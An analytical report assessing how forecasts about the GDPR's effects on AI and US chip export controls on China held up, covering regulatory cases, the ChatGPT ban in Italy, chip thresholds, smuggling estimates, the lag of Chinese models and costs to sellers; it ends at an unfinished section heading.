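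Wallace and Castro expected the GDPR's ban on using data for new purposes to slow innovation. They also warned that the right to have personal data erased could make AI systems less accurate or "even break" them, because they believed a system has to "remember" its training data to keep working. This is wrong for most neural networks, which do not use their training data after training, so a developer can delete someone's record from the dataset without affecting the trained model. A harder problem is that the model itself may contain personal data, since a language model can sometimes reproduce a name or phone number from its training text.

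The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It decided that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it, which regulators have to judge case by case. It also accepted that developers could train models without consent by relying on "legitimate interest". For this, a developer has to pass three tests:

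1. It has a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as building a chatbot.
2. It needs the personal data for that purpose and has no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. The rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. This depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect such a use of their data.

A regulator can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, make it delete data or, in the worst case, order it to delete the model. The opinion therefore left developers with a usable legal basis but also a risk they could not fully assess in advance.

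Meta intended to start training AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the project on 14 June. On 23 May 2025, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop the training, accepting in a preliminary ruling that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Meta resumed the project on 27 May, after the Irish regulator had reviewed its changes, which included clearer notices and an easier objection form.

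Meta's pause in the EU lasted more than 11 months. Meta also paused in Britain, where data protection law was still almost identical to the GDPR, but announced in September 2024, only three months later, that it would resume there. Much of the difference probably came from how regulators handled the case rather than the text of the law.

In August 2024 the Irish regulator took X, formerly Twitter, to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using European posts collected between May and August of that year, and in September it made the commitment permanent. Those posts were a small part of what X had for training.

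These cases better fit a prediction that the GDPR would cause delay and legal uncertainty than a prediction that it would deprive developers of training data. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of public web text throughout this period, including text about Europeans. The GDPR may have hurt smaller companies more, because they cannot spend a year negotiating with a regulator, but these cases involve only very large companies.

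### The proposal to relax the rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, which would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and operate AI. Another provision would allow some sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, to remain in training sets. The AI Act's postponement, proposed in the same package, had become law by December 2026, but the GDPR changes had not.

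The member states changed their minds about the new article within months. Their April 2026 draft explicitly opposed it, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled. But on 21 October the Council adopted a negotiating position that included the article, now numbered 88bis.

KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German AI website, explains that the Council's text would still require developers to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, and would let people object whatever the legal basis. Training sets could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

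noyb reads the same text very differently. It calls the change a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful automatically. KIberblick has a good argument on this point, because the new article refers to the GDPR's existing rule on legitimate interest, which includes the weighing of interests. But noyb is right that the safeguards the Council added mostly repeat duties that companies already have.

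noyb wrote that Germany supported the change, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that it voted against the Council's position, with Austria and Estonia. Both may be right, since the vote was on the whole package and, according to KIberblick, the German government's main objection was about trade secrets. Rudl adds that Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the cookie changes in advance.

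The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after it does. noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have proposed to the privacy rules. If the article passes, it will probably reduce legal risk more than it increases the supply of data, because developers already rely on legitimate interest.

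### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, which then blocked ChatGPT for Italian users. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that nothing kept children from using it. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding an age check, better privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of one's data.

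The ban gave economists an unusually clean test. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the authority acted for privacy reasons, not economic ones, and gave no warning. Companies therefore could not adapt in advance, although they could with the GDPR.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used difference-in-differences to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. They measured the daily quantity and quality of the code that more than 36,000 people published on GitHub, a platform for sharing software. Experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Less experienced ones produced more and better code for a short time after the ban. According to an online summary of the paper, this gain was about 10% over two days.

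Their first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), instead used hourly data on more than 8,000 professional programmers and found that output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. That loss amounts to about one working day per programmer, or about 0.4% of a working year. The paper also found that more Italians began using tools that get around internet blocks, which may partly explain the quick recovery.

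Surprisingly, beginners did better without ChatGPT. They may have been losing time on its mistakes, but the gain could also be due to chance in the sample, since the results changed so much between versions. Neither version shows a lasting loss. But programmers depend on AI far more now than in early 2023, so a similar ban today would probably do much more harm.

### Late products and threats to leave

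Wallace and Castro predicted that the GDPR would discourage "many foreign firms" from offering AI services in the EU. Several well-known products did arrive there late. The table lists the reasons companies or regulators gave and the length of each delay, counted from the first public release elsewhere.

| Product | First release | EU release | Delay | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
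| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | GDPR: the Irish regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | GDPR: the dispute over training data |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law (Digital Markets Act) |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Competition law (Digital Markets Act) |
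| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None given |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months | None specific |

Meta also announced in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable" regulatory environment, and press reports linked this mainly to the GDPR. The licences for Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025 barred companies based in the EU from using the multimodal models directly, but people in the EU could use products that other companies had built with them.

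None of the companies in the table blamed the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply at the time of most of these launches.

Companies' stated reasons for delays are not fully reliable, because Apple and Meta were both campaigning against the laws they blamed. A company may also start with a few countries because it lacks computing capacity or staff who speak the local languages. Bard and Claude were available in Britain from the start, even though British data protection law was almost the same as the EU's. The wording of the GDPR therefore cannot by itself explain their delays in the EU, though stricter or slower enforcement could. Sora, however, reached Britain late as well.

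Companies have threatened to leave Europe more often than they have left. In its annual report of February 2022, Meta warned that it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if it could not send data to the United States. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop the transfers. A new agreement between the EU and the United States allowed them in July, before Meta had to comply, so its warning was never tested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

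### What the early predictions missed

The debate from 2016 to 2018 was mostly about companies that make decisions about their own customers. Goodman and Flaxman discussed credit, insurance, advertising and social networks, and Wallace and Castro discussed automated financial advice and film recommendations. These companies know whose data they have and can ask for consent.

Developers of large language models collect text from the whole web, including facts about people who have never used their products and whom they have no practical way to ask for consent. Whether the GDPR allows this became the main legal dispute about the regulation and AI. None of these early predictions covered that dispute or the problem of chatbots inventing false claims about real people, which the Italian data protection authority objected to in 2023. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about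 them corrected, but a developer cannot correct one fact in a neural network as it would in a database.

Forecasters in 2018 could hardly have known about ChatGPT, so they were not careless in failing to predict how the GDPR would affect it. AI changed greatly between 2018 and 2023, though the GDPR's wording hardly did. Such changes in the technology limit how far ahead anyone can predict the effects of a general rule on AI.

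### Verdicts

| Prediction | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Goodman and Flaxman: people can demand an explanation of a decision | Borne out in 2025 |
| Wachter and colleagues: the GDPR contains no such right | Wrong, under the Court's 2025 ruling |
| Domingos: deep learning becomes illegal | Wrong |
| Wallace and Castro: the duty to explain makes AI less accurate | Unmeasured |
| Wallace and Castro: limits on reusing data slow AI development | Borne out for Meta, overall size unmeasured |
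| Wallace and Castro: many foreign firms hold back AI services | Borne out for delays, mostly wrong for lasting absence |
| Wallace and Castro: Europe becomes second-tier in AI | Unmeasured |

In 2025 the Court based the right on Article 15, which Wachter and colleagues had examined and considered too weak. Their reading of the law was therefore wrong, even if it was reasonable in 2017, and it is hard to defend by saying that the Court created the right instead of finding it in the text.

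American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, which is consistent with the last prediction. But Wallace and Castro said that the GDPR would cause this, and it may not have, since Europe was already behind in venture capital before 2018. Britain is a poor comparison for testing the GDPR's effect because it kept nearly the same law.

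## Whether export controls kept advanced computing from China

The US government imposed chip export controls in October 2022 to hold back computing and AI in China. Four years later, China has a small share of the world's AI chips and makes few competitive ones itself, but its best models are only months behind the best American ones.

### What officials and analysts expected

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set out the official aims in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons development and other military uses, and for intelligence and surveillance. It did not say how far behind China should fall, or by when.

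Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking in a speech less than a month earlier. He said, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. This goal is hard to test because nobody knows how large a lead was possible.

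In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, described four interdependent measures that cut China off from the best AI chips, the software for designing them, the equipment for manufacturing them, and the parts for building that equipment. Allen called this "strangling with an intent to kill". He wrote that the United States was trying to shut down the most advanced production line at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the think tank CNAS, also described the controls as "designed to freeze" China's advanced chip production.

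Most of these statements are about intentions, but they imply three predictions: China would get fewer advanced chips, it would make few of its own, and its AI models would fall behind. The third can be wrong even if the other two are right, since developers may find ways to build good models with fewer chips.

### How the rule defined a controlled chip

The 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for performance. Officials would normally refuse the licence. The score is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

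Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion such operations, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link speed is exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same score but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, and could sell it without a licence. It did the same with the much faster H100, whose Chinese version was the H800. The scores below follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

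| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A slower link wastes some of the chips' time, but engineers can reduce the loss by rearranging the work. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip that calculated three times as fast as the banned A100.

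CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that officials came to believe such chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability. In October 2023 they dropped the link-speed condition. A data-centre chip now needed a regular licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Officials added the density test to control slower modern chips, which a buyer could use in larger numbers, without also restricting outdated ones.

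Chips in two lower bands required a simpler, expedited licence. One band covered scores from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and the other covered scores of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 over an area of about 814 square millimetres, a density of 2.9, so it narrowly missed both bands.

The 2023 limits raised the cost of computing power in China without stopping sales of the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of the chips between their introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for them. Together they had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, so Chinese buyers paid roughly $82,000 for the equivalent of one H100. In one of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, the manufacturer's price for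 an H100 was about $25,000. This comparison overstates the extra cost, because the H20 has faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a finished model. The limits made training in China much more expensive but hindered the use of models less.

### Legal imports since the H20

The US government lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Under the resulting rule of January 2026, officials consider license applications case by case instead of normally refusing them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also limits total shipments of a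 chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers.

In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, that August. The US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

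Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts Nvidia's third-quarter licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips. Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping the chips to China.

McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain computing power that its own annual production would not match until 2028 or 2029. This scenario, which was not a forecast, assumed that China would want the chips. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that China refused most deliveries, and quotes a Georgetown researcher who says the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips. Low imports in 2026 are therefore only partly an effect of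 American controls.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has replaced part of the lost supply. The three estimates below come from Epoch AI's comparison and are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| Estimate by | Period | Median | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
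| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The two later estimates both rely partly on the Center's work. ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of the Center's method. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thinks investigators and journalists may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling.

Public allegations alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but courts have not yet ruled on most of them. Nearly 90% of the total comes from two cases, one involving servers made by Supermicro, an American company, and the other involving chips that appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. If the allegations in either case are wrong or exaggerated, the total will fall sharply.

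Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a summary of its research on the subject, reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling, though trade statistics from two countries rarely match exactly.

In late 2023, analysts at the Center for a New American Security found little smuggling but correctly predicted that it would grow.

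### China's share of the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Legal imports and domestic chips came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the total was about 1.9 million. The total would be 1.5 million with the low smuggling estimate and 2.8 million with the high one.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Smuggled chips, which this figure excludes, would add about three percentage points. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022, and put China's share at about 10% and America's at 72%. The two figures for China are compatible because the first is based on who owns the chips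 and the second on where they are.

According to McGuire, China accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Companies worldwide had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and if a fifth had gone to China, it would have had about 4 million. It had about 1.9 million, including smuggled and domestic chips, so by this rough estimate the controls may have reduced China's computing power to about half of what it would otherwise have been.

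This estimate could easily be too high. Nvidia's earlier revenue included gaming chips, and American companies have since begun spending far more on data centres, so China's share would probably have fallen anyway. Still, the evidence supports the first prediction. Chinese companies paid inflated prices for weakened chips and took legal risks to get better ones. They would have had little reason to do either if they could have bought as many of the better chips as they wanted.

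### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The estimates below of Huawei's total output account for both differences.

| Source | Comparison | 2026 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
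| McGuire, high assumptions for Huawei | Nvidia's output | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, middle assumptions | Nvidia's output | Under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's output | Under 4% | About 1% by 2028 without foreign memory |
| Institute for Progress | US output | 1–2% | Not stated |

Feith cites the Institute for Progress estimate in testimony-style remarks published by the Hudson Institute. All of these figures rely on Huawei's published plans and on guesses about its factories, not on audited production data. But Huawei remains far behind even in McGuire's high case, which doubles the highest public estimates of its production.

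Even these low figures may overstate what Chinese factories can produce. McGuire reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in violation of the controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* puts the number at two million and says that Huawei ordered them through shell companies. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and Huawei's 910C contains two. Three million dies would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs, almost four times McGuire's middle estimate of Huawei's production in 2025. Some or most of the chips Huawei sold as its own may therefore contain dies made by TSMC.

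The second prediction held for AI chips, but the October 2022 rule is only part of the reason. SMIC cannot make chips more advanced than the "7-nanometre" generation, the one Nvidia used for the A100, because it lacks the necessary equipment, which the United States and its allies began restricting under the first Trump administration. Huawei is also limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it did not have enough memory. The US government did not restrict exports of this memory until December 2024.

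The more ambitious version of the prediction was wrong. Allen wrote that the United States was trying to close SMIC's best production line, which then made 14-nanometre chips, and set Chinese chipmaking back. The controls slowed Chinese chipmakers, but SMIC has since moved to the more advanced 7-nanometre generation.

Limits on chipmaking equipment probably worked better than limits on chips because equipment is harder to smuggle. CSIS points out that chips are small and made by the millions, while the machines are heavy and need specialists to install and maintain them.

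### How far Chinese models are behind

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The two figures are compatible because Raschka used general benchmarks and Epoch AI published its estimate a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

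Earlier gaps were similar or larger. Epoch AI compared benchmark results from 2023 to 2025 and found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's comparable o1.

These comparisons use different tests, so they do not prove that the gap has shrunk from seven months to three. They also leave out models American companies have built but not released, and a developer can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks. But if the gap had grown to several years, any of these measures would show it, and none of them does.

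The third prediction was therefore right only in the weak sense that Chinese models are behind. Nobody had said how large the gap should become, so a gap of a few months does not contradict any official target. Anyone who expected the models to fall as far behind as the chips was wrong. Epoch AI's comparison begins after the controls took effect, so their effect on the gap has not been measured.

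### Why the computing gap is larger than the model gap

Training one leading model would take only a small part of the chips in China. Grok 4, for example, took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 FLOP per second, and at 40% of that speed it would complete about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 13 weeks. Training Grok 4 in that time would therefore take about 160,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China.

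The difficulty is gathering so many chips in one place. China's chips are spread across many companies, which also need them for experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

A company that follows the leader also needs less computing power. Being seven months behind cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, given the efficiency gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year that Epoch AI cites (5.3^(7/12) ≈ 2.6). This saving is too small to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, but followers also save compute because they know which methods work and can skip many failed experiments. They can also train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

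Another reason is that the controls took time to have an effect. Chips last for years, so companies could keep using the A800s and H800s they had bought before the 2023 revision. In 2023 CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on these stockpiles at first. Commerce officials had deliberately given little notice of the 2022 rule. When people complained, the officials replied in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. But Allen had observed that Chinese firms were already buying far more chipmaking equipment than they needed.

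The stockpiles become less useful with each new generation of Nvidia chips, so the controls' effect on Chinese models could still grow. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its main constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

Finally, Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in its May guidance that a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. But the company could generally rent the same chips from a foreign cloud company without a licence. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for rent worldwide. If Chinese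 developers rented 10% of these, they would have 50% more computing power than they have at home.

It is unclear how much computing power Chinese developers rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China's total supply, including rented chips. This is 800,000 more than Epoch AI's figures imply. Those figures exclude renting, but the two estimates also differ in other ways. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. If that is right, China's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to what its developers can use.

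CSET pointed out the rental gap in 2023, but the US government did not act on it until November 2026. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the new rule requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. Chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, also face additional licensing requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim is to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions remotely.

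The rule tests these explanations. If rented chips have kept Chinese models close to the frontier, the gap should widen in 2027 or 2028, provided the government enforces the rule. If efficiency and distillation matter more, the gap should change little.

### The case that the controls worked

McGuire makes the best case for the controls. He argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and lacks only computing power. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, a gap McGuire attributes mainly to the shortage of chips in China.

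Without export controls, China could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it could afford and had its own designs manufactured in Taiwan. It might then have caught up with the United States or overtaken it. By this argument, even a US lead of a few months would count as a success for the controls. The evidence on chips indicates that both China's imports and its domestic production would almost certainly have been higher without them. Whether China would have caught up depends on how much its models would have improved with more chips, which nobody has measured.

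China refused most of the H200s that the United States offered it, which is evidence against McGuire's view that its earlier refusal to import the much weaker H20s was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. China's government may be more willing to accept a shortage than McGuire assumed. If so, China would have bought fewer American chips even without the controls.

### The case that they failed

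In their critique for CSIS, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell accept that the controls briefly set China back. But they argue that the controls also provoked an all-out Chinese effort to become independent of Western chips, and that this effort could produce technology better than America's. They point to Huawei, which lost access to American technology in 2019 but was selling phones with advanced Chinese-made chips by 2024. They also cite DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Chinese developers can match leading models with fewer resources.

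Their argument assumes that without the controls, China would have kept relying on foreign chips and invested less in its own. This is doubtful, because China's effort to make its own chips began before the controls. Allen reported in 2022 that Huawei had already announced a plan for an all-Chinese supply chain. The controls probably sped up the effort.

DeepSeek is also a weak example of Chinese independence, since it trained R1's base model on Nvidia H800s, which the 2022 rule did not cover. According to SemiAnalysis, the company still ran its models mostly on Western hardware in 2025. Its success is better evidence that the 2022 rule set its limit badly than that China can do without American chips. The critics also cite laboratory results with carbon nanotubes and new transistor materials, but these have not yet raised Huawei's output above a few percent of Nvidia's.

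The critics have a stronger case about the models. If the purpose was to keep China from building AI with military uses, a delay of three to seven months is a small effect for four years of controls, unless China would otherwise have taken the lead.

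## What export controls cost chip sellers and how China replaced imports

To keep advanced chips out of China, the US government barred American companies from selling them to some of their largest customers. The companies warned that they would lose revenue and that China would build its own industry to replace them. Both warnings are hard to check, because Nvidia's total revenue has grown greatly since 2022 and China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years before then.

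### What companies and officials predicted

The Commerce Department does not appear to have forecast what its chip controls would cost American sellers. In its rules, it estimates the time companies spend on licence applications, but not the sales they lose if officials refuse. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues noted that there was no systematic evidence on how such losses compare with the gains in national security.

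On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the October rule, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China. Nvidia then warned investors that it could lose about $400 million of the sales it expected that quarter if Chinese customers did not want its alternative products or if the government did not grant licences (finanzen.at, 2022). Fortune (2022) reported this as a possible loss of up to $400 million.

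Nvidia said that sales of alternative products in China largely made up for the sales it lost to export controls. It reported revenue of $5.93 billion for the quarter, close to its forecast of $5.9 billion.

According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long complained that the controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and freeze American companies out of the market.

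### American suppliers of listed Chinese companies

Crosignani and colleagues have the best causal evidence on sellers' losses, although it concerns a related policy. The Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign organisations, such as Huawei and SMIC, that American firms need a licence to supply with certain goods. The economists took 732 Chinese organisations from three of these lists and used a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers.

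They then used a form of difference-in-differences. Each time a Chinese customer was added to a list, they compared its American suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China. The comparison ran from three years before the listing to three years after.

The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their workforce by 6.6%, and their operating profit by 25% of its average. Their capital investment did not change significantly. They also ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, perhaps because they feared these customers would pass goods on to listed ones. Over the next three years, they did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

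Suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5% relative to the general market in the 20 days after a listing. Crosignani and colleagues put the loss at $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all 156 of them. The dollar figures are less reliable than the percentage, because they appear to come from multiplying the average percentage fall by the average company's market value, which would be about $34 billion. If the largest companies' shares fell by a smaller percentage than the others', the total loss was less than $130 billion. The loss is also a one-time fall in market value, so it can't be compared with annual revenue.

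The estimated effects on revenue and employment may be somewhat too large. The economists excluded 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Selecting cases by investors' reactions favours those with large losses, though including all cases gave similar but noisier results.

The share price and accounting data end in 2022, so they barely cover the October 2022 rule. That rule was also easier to adapt to than restrictions on selling to listed customers, because Nvidia could redesign its chips to fall below the performance limits.

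### Nvidia's revenue from China

The figures below come from Nvidia's accounts, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters.

| Fiscal year ending in January | Total revenue | Revenue from China | Chinese share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
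| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

China accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue in 2021, according to PaySpace Magazine's *Nvidia faces ban amidst US-China tech war*, but Nvidia counted revenue by country differently then.

Total revenue rose mainly because American companies were building AI data centres. Nvidia's revenue from US customers grew from $31.5 billion to $149.6 billion in these two years. Its revenue from China also doubled in the first year, when Nvidia was selling the H20 freely, but fell by 21% in the second.

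Despite this growth, Nvidia may have sold less than it would have without the controls. In the year to January 2026, its revenue outside China grew by 86%. If its Chinese revenue had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $47 billion, $27 billion more than Nvidia received there.

The true loss was probably smaller. The American boom was exceptional, and China's government was discouraging purchases for part of that year. If Nvidia could sell every chip it was able to make, the chips it could not sell to China went to other buyers. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, likewise said in November 2026 that because Nvidia had a backlog of orders for newer chips, new restrictions would not reduce its total revenue, Technopolis News reports.

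Nvidia also records some Chinese demand as sales to other countries, such as when a cloud company based in Singapore buys its chips and rents them to a Chinese developer. Technopolis News cites critics who say as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue depends on demand linked to China. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers now puts this revenue at risk. The investment bank Jefferies predicted the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, or 10–14% of the latest quarter's revenue, annualised.

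The clearest cost in the accounts is the H20 write-down, because measuring it doesn't require guessing what Nvidia would otherwise have sold. Nvidia initially estimated the charge at $5.5 billion when the licence requirement began in April 2025 (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). It eventually recorded $4.5 billion for unsold chips and supplies it had already agreed to buy, about as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold that quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

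### Equipment makers

Companies that make equipment for chip factories have a very different record. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that the three largest American ones, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their revenue faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly estimated. The leading Dutch and Japanese suppliers also did better in China than elsewhere.

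CSIS thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese chipmakers expected tighter controls and bought equipment early. In July 2024 the chief executives of two Dutch suppliers, ASML and ASM, told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall soon because customers were struggling to absorb what they had already bought.

Early purchases can make a rule that harms suppliers look profitable for them. Suppose a chipmaker planned to buy 10 machines a year from an American supplier for four years, but instead buys 20 a year for two years and then none. The supplier's sales to the chipmaker double at first, although it sells 40 machines either way. If the chipmaker uses the extra time to switch to a Chinese supplier, the American supplier loses all the sales it would have made to that chipmaker after the fourth year.

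There are signs that Chinese chipmakers are replacing American tools. American equipment makers told CSIS for a 2025 study that this was making their sales in China grow much more slowly. But these companies want looser controls, and nobody can observe how fast their sales would have grown otherwise.

### The reversals on the H20 and H200

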